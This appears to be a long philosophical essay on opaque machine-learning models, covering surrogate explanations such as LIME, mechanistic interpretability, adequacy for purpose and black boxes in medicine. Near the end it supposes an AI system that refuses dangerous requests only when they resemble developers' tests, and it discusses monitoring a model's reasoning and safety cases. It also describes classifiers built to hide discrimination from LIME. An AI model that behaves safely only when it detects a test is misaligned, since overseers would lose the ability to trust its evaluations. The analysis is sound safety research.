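In 2022 the Event Horizon team tested these models against eleven facts. Five came from the telescope's own data on the size and shape of the source, four from other observations, such as the source's brightness at other wavelengths, and two concerned how much the source varies. None of the standard models matched all eleven, though two matched the nine that don't concern variability. Six models with less standard assumptions passed at first, but each failed at least one test when the team ran the simulations for longer.

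The team couldn't say what was wrong. The models may leave out some physics, one of the eleven facts may be wrong, or the simulations may have predicted one of them badly for numerical reasons. Doboszewski and Elder call the models opaque because scientists can't tell which features account for their successes and failures.

When a model's prediction fails, whether the model is simple or complex, the fault may lie in any of its assumptions or in the measurement. In a simple model, scientists can usually change one assumption at a time and follow what happens. That is much harder in these black hole simulations, where each change affects a long calculation. The same type of simulation causes less concern for M87*, because a clear group of models fits the observations of that black hole.

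The comparison with observations was a good outside test, but it showed the team only that something was wrong, not what to repair. Outside evidence can be enough for someone deciding whether to use a method, but someone who has to fix it needs to know more about the inside. Doboszewski and Elder acknowledge that if the asteroid network had made many mistakes, its opacity might have made them hard to find and correct.

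A reliable method also doesn't necessarily help anyone understand its target. Helen Meskhidze argues that machine learning can help cosmologists understand the universe because they use it alongside simulations built from physical factors already known to be important for the universe's large-scale structure. These simulations follow a huge number of particles as gravity pulls them together.

This is plausible when machine learning helps cosmologists apply what is already in the simulations. It wouldn't explain a pattern that the simulations leave out. It also requires the surrounding models to be well understood. The models of Sagittarius A* aren't, even though people wrote every equation in them.

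### Outside the tested range

A cosmology project shows that a method can do well in tests and still fail elsewhere. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2022) trained a machine learning model on about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes. It could estimate the amount of matter in a universe to within about 10% from data on just one of its galaxies. But models trained on galaxies from the IllustrisTNG simulations couldn't do this for galaxies from the SIMBA simulations, or vice versa.

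The method would have looked reliable in every test within one set of simulations. It had presumably learned something specific to how each set forms galaxies, but because it was opaque, nobody could easily tell what. This is a serious problem for an astronomer who wants to use it on a real galaxy, since the real universe may differ from both sets.

John Wentworth, who writes on the forum LessWrong, has argued that black-box models can generally fail when conditions change, because they capture only which outputs have gone with which inputs. A model of a system's inner parts may still work, because its user can figure out how the change affects each part.

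A pendulum makes the point. Suppose someone trains a network on the lengths of many pendulums and the time each takes to swing back and forth. For a pendulum 1 metre long, the network will predict about 2.0 seconds. On the moon the real time is 4.9 seconds, but the network has no way to predict this, because every pendulum in its data swung under the same gravity. A physicist can use the formula for small swings,

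T = 2π√(L/g)

where T is the time, L the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. She replaces the Earth's 9.81 metres per second squared with the moon's 1.62 and gets the right answer.

The physicist's formula has a limited range too. If she releases the pendulum on Earth from 90 degrees, a full swing takes 2.37 seconds, but the formula gives 2.01, about 15% too short. A model of inner parts can fail when new conditions make one of its idealisations important. Her advantage is that she can look up the formula's assumption that the angle is small and see that it no longer holds.

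Wentworth's claim is therefore best read as describing what usually happens. The weather networks' trouble with record-breaking weather fits it, but FourCastNet succeeded with strong cyclones in an ocean where its training data contained none. Networks can work outside the range of their data in some respects, but their users have trouble telling in advance which ones.

Doboszewski and Elder answer that scientists should then look for agreement with independent methods. How much this helps depends on how independent the methods are. Suppose two imaging programs each add a particular false feature to 10% of their pictures. If their mistakes are independent, both will add it to only 1% of pictures. If the mistakes come from a shared assumption, both may add it to the same 10%, and the second program's agreement will add no evidence that the feature is real. To tell which case they face, scientists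 need to know something about what went into each method, including its training data. For example, two networks trained on IllustrisTNG galaxies could give the same answer for every galaxy they were shown and both be wrong about the ones from SIMBA.

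## Simplified explanations of opaque models

When a bank's neural network rejects a loan application, evidence that the network is usually right doesn't explain why it rejected this one. A common response is to build a simpler model that imitates the network and use it to explain the decision. This surrogate is a model of another model, and it leaves out or misdescribes most of what it models. As with gases and cities, the question is which of these omissions and errors are harmless.

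### A linear surrogate for a product

LIME, a widely used method from 2016, builds a surrogate for one decision at a time. Fleisher describes roughly this procedure:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the input, for instance by changing the income on a loan application or greying out parts of a photograph.
2. Run the opaque model on each copy.
3. Fit a linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original.
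4. Report which inputs have the largest weights in the linear model.

Suppose the opaque model computes f(x, y) = xy. A user who doesn't know this wants to explain its output at (1, 1), which is 1. She tries the model on four altered copies of this input, all equally far from (1, 1).

| x | y | Opaque model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
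| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.20 |

The opaque model's average output is 0.90 when x is 0.9 and 1.10 when x is 1.1. An increase of 0.2 in x therefore goes with an increase of 0.2 in the output, which gives x a weight of 1. The same holds for y, and the overall average is 1, so the best linear fit is

g(x, y) = 1 + (x − 1) + (y − 1) = x + y − 1

At (1.1, 1.1) the surrogate gives 1.20 and the opaque model 1.21. At (3, 3) the surrogate gives 5 and the opaque model 9. The error is

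xy − (x + y − 1) = (x − 1)(y − 1)

The surrogate's error stays small as long as one input is very close to 1 and the other isn't far away. The user can't write down the formula for this error because she doesn't know f. She can find the surrogate's range of validity only by running both models on more inputs.

The surrogate also misdescribes how the opaque model works, since it adds where f multiplies. This can matter even where their outputs agree. Near (0, 2), the best linear surrogate is 2x, so a report based on it would give y no weight. Changing y alone leaves the output at zero, but y determines how much the output changes with x. If y were 5, each unit of x would add 5 to the output instead of 2. Leaving y out is therefore harmless when explaining why the output is zero, but not when advising someone who might change both inputs.

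### Fleisher's defence

Critics say that such methods offer rationalisations. A surrogate computes something different from the original model and sometimes gives different outputs, so they conclude that it can't help anyone understand the original to a useful degree. Fleisher accepts that a surrogate differs in both ways, and points out that nobody would need the original if a readable surrogate matched it on every input. But he rejects the critics' conclusion, because students learn something about gases from the ideal gas law even though it also misdescribes its target and gives inexact numbers.

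On his account, someone understands why a thing happened if she accepts an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. He then looks for signs that a surrogate's falsehoods are idealisations rather than mistakes. The falsehoods should make the surrogate simple enough to follow and show what makes no difference, as LIME does when it greys out the background behind a cat. They may also hide some real difference-makers so that a pattern people care about stands out.

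Fleisher illustrates the last of these with a model of vampire bats, which share blood with bats that failed to feed that night. The model treats the bats as an infinite, asexual population whose members meet in pairs. These assumptions are far from true, but they let biologists see how returning favours can pay off in the long run. LIME similarly leaves out the effects of large changes to the input, because small changes are usually the ones a loan applicant can make.

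Buijsman would object to the word "causal". *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (2026) argues that a trained model is a mathematical object, so strictly speaking only the computer running it contains causes. But he thinks we can still ask how the output would differ if the input were different, and Fleisher's argument requires little more than that.

Fleisher shows that a surrogate can give understanding, but not that existing ones do. He admits that different methods often disagree about which features mattered for the same decision. The comparison with gases also suggests that people need to know a surrogate's limits. Chemists know where the ideal gas law breaks down, but an applicant who receives a chart of LIME's weights usually isn't told how far she can rely on them.

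### Toy surrogates

A local surrogate can also change for trivial reasons. Suppose the user had tried f at (1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 3) and counted the four results equally. The best linear fit would then have been 2x + 2y − 4, with weights twice as large as before. LIME limits this problem by giving close copies extra weight, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

Partly because of such instability, Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, prefers very simple surrogates for the whole opaque model, such as short decision trees. In one of his examples, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted the risk of type 2 diabetes, and Bastani and colleagues extracted a single tree from it. The tree was less accurate than the forest, but people in a user study answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree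 than with a list of rules. A patient could see from the tree that lower cholesterol together with less smoking affected how the model would classify her.

Páez doesn't think the usual kinds of idealisation fit these surrogates. They aren't Galilean, because nobody plans to correct them later, and a fully corrected surrogate would be the opaque model again. They aren't minimalist either, he argues, because a minimalist model has to find the factors that make the difference, and many surrogates that rely on different features can be about equally accurate.

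Páez values simplified representations of opaque models for what they let people do, such as work out how the output would change if the input did. This view builds on his earlier paper *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), which argues that explanations have to be true but that people can gain understanding from representations that aren't. Researchers can test this understanding by checking what people can do with the representations, and Páez insists that they should. He cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers on one type of explanation included a study with users.

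His argument from the number of surrogates is less persuasive, because surrogates that fit the data equally well may not be equally right about the model. If income and savings rise and fall together in a bank's records, one surrogate tree may use income and another savings, with equal accuracy. But the bank can test the opaque model itself by changing the income on an application, leaving the savings alone, and seeing whether the decision changes.

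A good surrogate also doesn't show what would happen to the patient. The diabetes tree describes how the forest classifies people. If the forest relies on a misleading correlation, as the pneumonia models did with asthma, a faithful tree will repeat it. Páez accepts that these surrogates don't supply causal knowledge by themselves.

### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. A surrogate, a simpler model built to approximate the black box, misrepresents it wherever their outputs differ. Even where the outputs agree, the surrogate may use different features, so it shows at most how the black box might work (a how-possibly explanation).

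Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that this gap can be exploited. They built classifiers that relied on a sensitive feature such as race for real people, but on a harmless feature for the artificial copies that LIME generates, which tend to look unlike real data. LIME's explanations then pointed to the harmless feature. A bank could use the same trick to hide discrimination from an auditor.

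Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read from the start, so that the model is its own explanation. Rudin argues that for many tasks such models are no less accurate than opaque ones, and two of Páez's own examples support her. Jung and colleagues used about 165,000 court cases to build a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It used only a defendant's age and past failures to appear in court, and did about as well as random forests that used 64 features. Letham and colleagues made short lists of rules for predicting strokes that were comparable to some more complex methods. Páez discusses both as toy surrogates, but they are the kind of model Rudin recommends, because their makers derived them from records of defendants and patients, not from the outputs of an opaque model.

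Her case is strong for data like this, which has a modest number of named quantities. Caruana's readable pneumonia model supports it, since it was about as accurate as the earlier neural networks. If a readable model does as well as an opaque one, the builder can use the readable one and doesn't need a surrogate. Her case is weaker for photographs and translation, where Fleisher notes that many developers find deep networks have a clear advantage. A readable model can still be wrong about the world, but readability let doctors find the asthma rule.

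### Sullivan's test for deceptive explanations

Rudin is right that a simplified explanation will be false somewhere. Sullivan (2024) argues in *SIDEs* that this alone is not an objection, because scientists use the ideal gas law even though it is false too. She contrasts this law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This assumption put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it.

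To separate successful idealisations from deceptive explanations, Sullivan proposes to ask:

1. What is the explanation for, and does that purpose suit the setting?
2. What kind of idealisation does the method use, and what justifies it?
3. Which standards does that kind of idealisation have to meet, and does the method pass a test of them?
4. Do the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and its limits?

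An explanation fails if it falls short at any stage, or if the stages don't fit together. As a trial, Sullivan treats LIME and similar methods as minimalist idealisations, which should distort only what makes no difference. She suggests several rules for testing this. Let b be the black box, e the surrogate, X the full set of input features, and I the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant:

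map: b(x) = e(x) for every input x

elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X) for every subset Y of I

The map rule compares only outputs, so a surrogate could pass it for the wrong reasons. The elimination rule checks the reasons by removing every subset of the supposedly irrelevant features and seeing whether the black box still gives the same decision. Checking every subset matters when either of two features is enough for a decision. Suppose a bank's model approves anyone with a high income or large savings, and an applicant has both. The model still approves the applicant if either one is removed, but not if both are. An explanation that called both irrelevant would pass if the bank removed one feature at a time, but it would fail Sullivan's rule, which also requires removing them together.

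A third rule, which she calls prob, requires only that one of the others hold with a probability above some threshold. It could suit an engineer looking for bugs, but a rejected applicant wants the actual reason, not the most probable one.

Sullivan concludes that the leading methods often fail. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. She knows of no experiment that tests elimination directly, but results like Slack's suggest that the methods don't reliably satisfy it.

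Her map rule seems too strict for a local surrogate, which is meant to be accurate only near one input. A fairer rule would require a stated region and error tolerance. For example, the surrogate x + y − 1 is off by at most 0.01 when x and y are both between 0.9 and 1.1. Anyone can check that claim, and users can see from it when to stop relying on the surrogate.

Asking about an explanation's purpose, as Sullivan does, reveals a different fault. Some methods look for a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as paying off a debt. This can be useful advice, but if the applicant's sex was the main reason for the rejection, presenting the debt as the explanation would hide discrimination. Whether it is acceptable to leave out the applicant's sex depends on what the bank says the explanation is for.

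The last stage is hard to pass because people tend to trust explanations too much, as Masters, Gallagher and colleagues demonstrated in a user study. Explanations can also deceive people unintentionally, which Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces to technical limits, users' biases and organisations' priorities. Making explanations more faithful to the model doesn't necessarily help. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, reports that users can find faithful explanations arbitrary and be convinced by explanations that may have little to do with what the model did.

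Sullivan suggests combining several methods, much as chemists keep incompatible models of the same bond. This could help because attacks designed to fool LIME didn't work against SHAP, another popular method. But someone would need a rule for weighing conflicting explanations, and several explanations may only confuse an applicant. Sullivan therefore thinks this may mainly help engineers who audit models.

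### Replacing parts of the network

LIME queries the opaque model without looking inside it. Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside, but it too relies on simplified substitutes. A prominent example is Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which studies language models. These models predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. Their attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, alternate with layers of ordinary nodes. A single node often responds to several unrelated things.

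The researchers trained a substitute for the ordinary nodes. It has many more units than the layers it replaces, but only a few are active at any time. People can often say what an active unit responds to, such as mentions of Texas. When the researchers put the substitute into an 18-layer test model, the modified model's top prediction for the next word matched the original's on about half of the test prompts.

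To study a particular prompt, they then add an error term wherever the substitute differs from the original:

original value = substitute's value + error

The researchers also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. The patched model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This isn't evidence that the substitute is right, because the researchers built in the agreement. The error term is useful because it shows how much of the computation the readable part leaves unexplained.

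A surrogate patched to be right at one point can still mispredict the effect of a change. In the product example, the surrogate x + y − 1 gives 5 at (3, 3), so an error term of 4 brings it to the correct total, 9. If x rises to 3.1 and the error term stays at 4, the patched surrogate gives 9.1, while the opaque model gives 9.3.

The researchers therefore test their explanations by intervening on the original model. In a companion paper, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Based on the traced units, the model appeared to go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step matters for that prompt. They reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of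 the prompts they tried.

Because the method holds the attention patterns fixed, it doesn't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. Anthropic extended it to part of that question in July 2025. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers took an approach closer to Rudin's and trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. The parts responsible for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers could follow some of them in full. For example, they traced how a model chooses the correct quotation mark to end a piece of text in a program. But such models take far more computation to train than ordinary models of the same ability.

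### Several explanations for one network

Even a complete record of what happens inside a network may fit more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that different algorithms could fit the same part.

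The small network described earlier, whose output is 1 only if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, shows how this can happen. Its node h₁ adds up the inputs, its node h₂ is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. One reading is that h₁ represents whether at least one input is 1, h₂ represents whether both are, and the output is 1 if at least one is but not both. Another is that the two nodes together store the number of ones, and the output is 1 if that number is one. Copying node values from a run on one pair of inputs to a run on another supports both readings. The first always predicts the result if a researcher copies one node at a time and counts any positive output as 1, and the second always does if she copies both nodes together.

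The second reading leaves out what each node computes. Someone who only wants to predict the output doesn't need that information, but an engineer who plans to switch off h₂ does. Without h₂, the network would output "yes" when both inputs are 1, and only the first reading lets the engineer predict this.

Redundant parts raise a further problem. Suppose a network contains two groups of nodes, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. One explanation includes the first group and omits the second as irrelevant, while a rival explanation does the reverse. Either group can be removed safely only while the other keeps working, so an engineer who trusted both explanations and removed both groups would break the network. Méloux and colleagues accept that people who only want to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation. Even then, anyone who claims that a part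 doesn't matter has to specify which other parts are assumed to stay in place.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) questions the test of causal abstraction. The test relies on a map from the network's internal values to the simple model's variables. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be mapped to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

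One of these assumptions is that different inputs produce different values inside the network. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and a layer holds only the value z = x₁ + 2x₂. The four possible pairs of inputs give z = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a lookup table can turn z into any fact about the inputs, such as "both inputs are 1" or "the inputs differ". A researcher could then claim to have found that fact in the layer, even if the table computed it and the network never used it.

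Sutter and colleagues also tried this on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The models couldn't do the task, but with a flexible enough map they matched an algorithm for it perfectly on the intervention test.

Passing the test doesn't show that the details omitted from an explanation are harmless, unless researchers limit the map between the explanation and the network and can defend that limit. Restricting the map to linear functions is a reasonable start, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, which may not always be true. Researchers can also repeat the analysis on an untrained network. If the explanation fits that network equally well, its fit to the trained network isn't evidence of what the trained network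 has learned.

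## How the question and the stakes change what must be known

An explanation of a network can leave out what one node does if the reader only wants to predict the output, but not if they plan to switch that node off. Whether any part of a model can stay a black box depends on who is using the model, for what purpose, under which conditions, and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Adequacy for purpose

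Most models contain assumptions that their makers know to be false, so there is little point in testing whether a whole model is true. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, adds that people who think good results have confirmed a model may trust its other results without good reason. She proposes testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Her main definition is roughly:

M is adequate for P in context C ⇔ people who use M in context C are very likely to achieve P

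M is the model, P is the purpose, and C is the context, which covers the kind of user, the method they follow and the circumstances. One of Parker's examples is a computer model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. Its purpose is to predict whether the water will pass a danger level at certain places on the US coast within 48 hours. The users are forecasters at the National Hurricane Center who follow a set method, and the circumstances are a climate like today's and no power cuts. If the purpose or any part of the context changes, the model may stop being adequate even if its code stays the same.

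On this view, opacity can make a model inadequate for one purpose and not for another. A set of equations can describe its target very accurately but be too complicated for users to find an explanation in it. The same equations may still be adequate for prediction. Some purposes also include requirements on how the model works inside, for example that it predict whether something will happen and do so for roughly the right reasons. Parker describes a study of water policy in the Rhine delta in which the researchers valued their model's transparency because they wanted to explore policies together with the people affected.

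According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), climate scientists gave some models less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

Judging a model by its adequacy for a purpose works best when the evaluator knows the purpose. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues that this approach can fail when the people who produce data are separate from those who use it. Similarly, if one company builds a trained network and thousands of others use it, the company can't test it for purposes it has never heard of.

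### Four people and one classifier

Several people can also have different purposes for one system. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, sorts their questions into four kinds, which he takes from David Marr's work on how to explain the mind:

1. What does the system do, meaning which outputs does it give for which inputs?
2. Why does it do that, meaning which facts about the world does its behaviour track?
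3. How does it get from input to output?
4. Where, in which physical parts, do the steps take place?

Someone can know what a program computes without knowing how it does so. The sum 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) comes to −1. A program can work outwards from the inner brackets (2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1), or it can go from left to right and flip signs where the brackets require it (5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1). Just after reading the 3, it would hold −1 if it used the first method and 6 if it used the second. Hupkes and colleagues looked for such differences inside trained networks and found that the left-to-right method fit more closely. An engineer whose network fails on longer sums probably needs to know which method it uses, though someone who only wants the answer does not.

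Zednik matches the questions to people's roles. A bank clerk who enters a loan applicant's details has to know what the program accepts, such as the format for a date of birth. The applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down. Answering her often means looking at the world the program learned from rather than its inner workings. "How" questions matter mainly to engineers, but "where" questions can also matter to others, such as someone who wants to know which country's laws apply to her data.

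A network that classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless gives at least four people something different to find out.

| Person | Question | Must know | May ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Why does the network fail on some photographs, and how can I fix it? | How the training data arose and what drives the errors | How melanoma develops |
| Doctor | Should I recommend a biopsy? | What the score means, how often it is wrong for patients like hers, and which photographs the network can't handle | The weights |
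| Patient | Should I agree to a biopsy? | The chance of cancer, the risks of a biopsy and of waiting, and whether anyone has tested the network on similar skin | The network's design |
| Biologist | What does a mole's appearance reveal about how the cancer develops? | Which visual features the network uses, and what connects them with the disease | The score at which the network recommends a biopsy |

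Suppose the network flags 95% of melanomas and clears 80% of harmless moles. In a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 moles are melanomas, it flags 190 melanomas and 160 harmless moles, so a flagged mole has a 54% chance of being a melanoma. In a screening programme where only 10 of every 1,000 moles are melanomas, it flags nine or ten melanomas and 198 harmless moles, so the chance is below 5%. The doctor therefore has to know which group her patient comes from, and she cannot learn that from the network's weights.

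The biologist can ignore these percentages, but she needs to know which features the network uses. If it relies on uneven borders, she can ask what makes a tumour grow unevenly, but if it relies on surgical ink, she has learned about surgeons' practice rather than tumour growth.

The engineer also needs to know about the ink, but how much more she needs to know depends on the repair she chooses. She can crop the ink out of the photographs without knowing which nodes respond to it, but she would have to find those nodes to remove the response by editing the network directly.

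### How the cost of error changes the evidence needed

Two people may ask the same question and still need different amounts of evidence. Anyone who accepts a hypothesis might be wrong, and the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad the mistake would be. Philosophers call the risk of such a mistake inductive risk.

A simple calculation shows how it works. Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true, c₁ the cost of accepting it if it is false, and c₂ the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it has the lower expected cost if

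(1 − p)c₁ < pc₂, which means p > c₁/(c₁ + c₂)

If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a probability just above 50% is enough to accept it. If wrongly accepting it is 99 times as bad, the probability has to be above 99%.

Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, applies this idea to networks that scientists use to explain phenomena. She compares the melanoma classifier with the network that predicted sexual orientation from faces. People have used theories that read a person's nature from the face to justify racism, sexism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination in much of the world. Wrongly accepting such a theory could do great harm, so she concludes that it needs stronger evidence than a rival theory would.

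Sullivan concludes from this that researchers need stronger outside evidence connecting the model with its target, and that they also need to know more about the model itself. To explain anything with a trained network, researchers have to extract claims from it, such as "without this pattern, the network would not have classified the mole as a melanoma", and these claims can be wrong. She argues that higher stakes require more detailed claims and more certainty that they are faithful to the network. If a more reliable method of interpretation needs much more computing power, researchers with a high-stakes model should still use it.

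The demand for outside evidence follows directly from the argument about risk, but the demand for transparency follows only in part. If an explanation depends on a claim about what the network uses, a mistake in that claim can ruin the explanation, so higher stakes call for better evidence about the network. But researchers can become surer of a claim without making it more detailed, and how much detail they need seems to depend mostly on their question.

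The better evidence can also come from outside the network. Researchers could photograph the same people with different hairstyles and see whether the network's answers changed, much as Winkler and colleagues did with moles and ink. More testing can supply some of the transparency Sullivan asks for, if researchers vary the right things.

Sullivan limits her argument to explaining and understanding, and allows that people who only want to use a model may need less transparency, even in some high-stakes settings. For them, testing can often replace knowing how the model works inside. They need test cases like the ones they will meet, enough of them, and a way to check the answers. Getting enough cases is hard when even rare mistakes are unacceptable. To be 95% confident that a network errs less than once in a million cases, testers need about three million cases without an error, which is impractical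 if checking each one requires a biopsy. Knowing what drives the output is especially valuable in such cases, because it can reveal or rule out a whole class of mistakes at once.

In a companion chapter, *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, Sullivan argues that the setting also affects which explanation people are owed. She compares COMPAS, the program that American courts use, with an imaginary, equally opaque program that predicts cancer. Suppose both use a person's postcode, and in one district the police make more arrests and old industrial waste causes more cancer. A doctor can reasonably offer someone extra screening because cancer is more common there, but a judge who refuses parole because reoffending is more common there hasn't given the prisoner a good enough reason. Sullivan adds that a judge shouldn't sentence you for what your identical twin did, even though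 a doctor may rely on what worked for your twin. The judge therefore needs to know more about how the program reached its result for this prisoner.

Sullivan also thinks that whether someone counts as understanding a system depends on the stakes. To understand a recommendation program, a person who gets a doctor's name from it must be able to answer more what-if questions about the program than a person who gets a news article. This claim is less convincing, because if both can answer the same questions, they seem to understand their programs equally well, and the patient just has more reason to learn more. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, instead take account of values by including practical and social goals among the purposes a model has to serve.

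### The dispute in medicine

In medicine, both sides appeal to the stakes. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London points out that statistical methods often outperform clinicians at diagnosis and prediction, and that professionals overestimate their own ability. Because lives depend on these decisions, he sees the stakes as a reason to use the more accurate method.

Doctors have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations that were wrong. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong.

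These examples support relying on tested results, but a successful trial in one hospital is weaker evidence about another hospital for a network than for a drug. Aspirin acts on bodies, which are much the same from one hospital to the next. A network's performance also depends on how each hospital takes photographs and keeps records.

Durán and Jongsma defend black boxes in medicine on the basis of computational reliabilism. But they call a justified belief in a network's diagnosis "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on it, because the doctor still has to work out what would be best for the patient. Questions about responsibility and patients' autonomy also remain open. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They mention common fears, including that black boxes prevent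 accountability and make bias harder to detect.

Patients rarely need to know how a treatment works to consent to it. They can agree to take lithium, for example, although its mechanism isn't fully understood. This weakens the objection that black boxes prevent proper consent because nobody can explain their advice. A more serious problem is that a network that reports only "biopsy" or "no biopsy" hides a value judgement. Suppose its developers consider a missed melanoma 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the calculation above, the network should recommend a biopsy whenever the chance of melanoma is above 2%. A patient who scars badly might prefer to wait unless the chance is above 5%. She needs to know her own probability and the network's cut-off, and a doctor can tell her both without explaining the network's weights.

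Accountability is harder to establish without examining the network. If the network misses a melanoma, its test record may show that the doctor was right to rely on it, but not whether the fault lay in the photograph, the training data or the software. The patient may never learn who could have prevented the mistake unless someone with access to the data and the network investigates. That is a good reason to give investigators access, but not to require every doctor to understand the network.

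Critics also question whether the most accurate network leads to the best care. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to the charge that preferring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may prefer such systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers have to take this into account. Suppose doctors are right 85% of the time on their own. If they follow a 95% accurate black box in a random half of their cases, they will be right 90% of the time overall. If they follow a 92% accurate interpretable model in a random 90% of their cases, they will be right 91.3% of the time. This argument depends on how doctors behave now, and it would no longer hold if they learned to trust well-tested black boxes.

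*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI systems more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a strong case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This distinction seems sensible, because a doctor who makes the final decision can consider evidence that the network never received.

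### When the trained model is itself the target

Doctors use networks to learn about patients, but sometimes the trained network is itself the target of study. For example, before a company releases a system that can write and run programs, it may ask whether the system will behave safely in conditions that nobody has tested.

This changes which details count as mere implementation. Both methods of computing factorials give the same answer, but the company can't assume that the procedures its system might be using are equivalent. Two procedures that agree in every test may behave differently outside the tests, so the answer to the company's question may depend on which one the system uses.

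Suppose system A refuses all dangerous requests, while system B refuses only those that resemble the developers' tests. Both would pass every test. A developer who doesn't know which one she has built can compare the probabilities using Bayes' rule:

P(B | results)/P(A | results) = [P(B)/P(A)] × [P(results | B)/P(results | A)]

The last factor is 1, because both systems would give the same results. If the developer thought at first that B was a tenth as likely as A, she should still think so after ten million tests of the same kind. Further tests help only if they differ from the earlier ones in a way that would change B's behavior, and she may not know what that is. Evidence from inside the system could distinguish A from B. She might find internal values that respond to signs of a test, change them, and see whether the system stops refusing. Mechanistic interpretability researchers run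 such experiments, but so far they can explain only part of what a large model does.

Scientists face a similar problem when they model how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. They don't want to wait for an accident, so they test the model on other materials in other places. Parker calls this indirect testing. If the tests took place on flat land and the reactor stands among hills, success is only weak evidence that the model will work at the reactor. The modellers can at least check which terms in their equations the hills would affect, but the developer of a network usually has no such equations.

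Parker also points out that a model can predict well because large errors cancel, as they partly did for carbon dioxide. A developer who doesn't know how her system succeeds can't tell whether it relies on errors cancelling, which may not happen under new conditions.

Even here, some internal details, such as the make of the computer chip, will usually make no difference. The developer may also be able to ask an easier question, as Parker recommends to evaluators who can't show that a model is adequate for their first purpose. A company that can't show its system to be safe in all conditions might still show that it is safe enough when it has no internet access and a person approves each action.

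Developers call a structured argument of this sort, with evidence for a stated use and setting, a safety case. Some of the evidence can come from monitoring. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can check it for signs of trouble. A model's monitorability is how well such checks reveal what it is doing. In September 2026 OpenAI published documents on the reduced monitorability of its model GPT-6 Astra and on safety cases. When monitoring reveals less, a safety case has to rely more on tests and on limits to what the system can do. Since the tests may not distinguish A from B, those limits should be strong enough to prevent serious harm even if the system is B.
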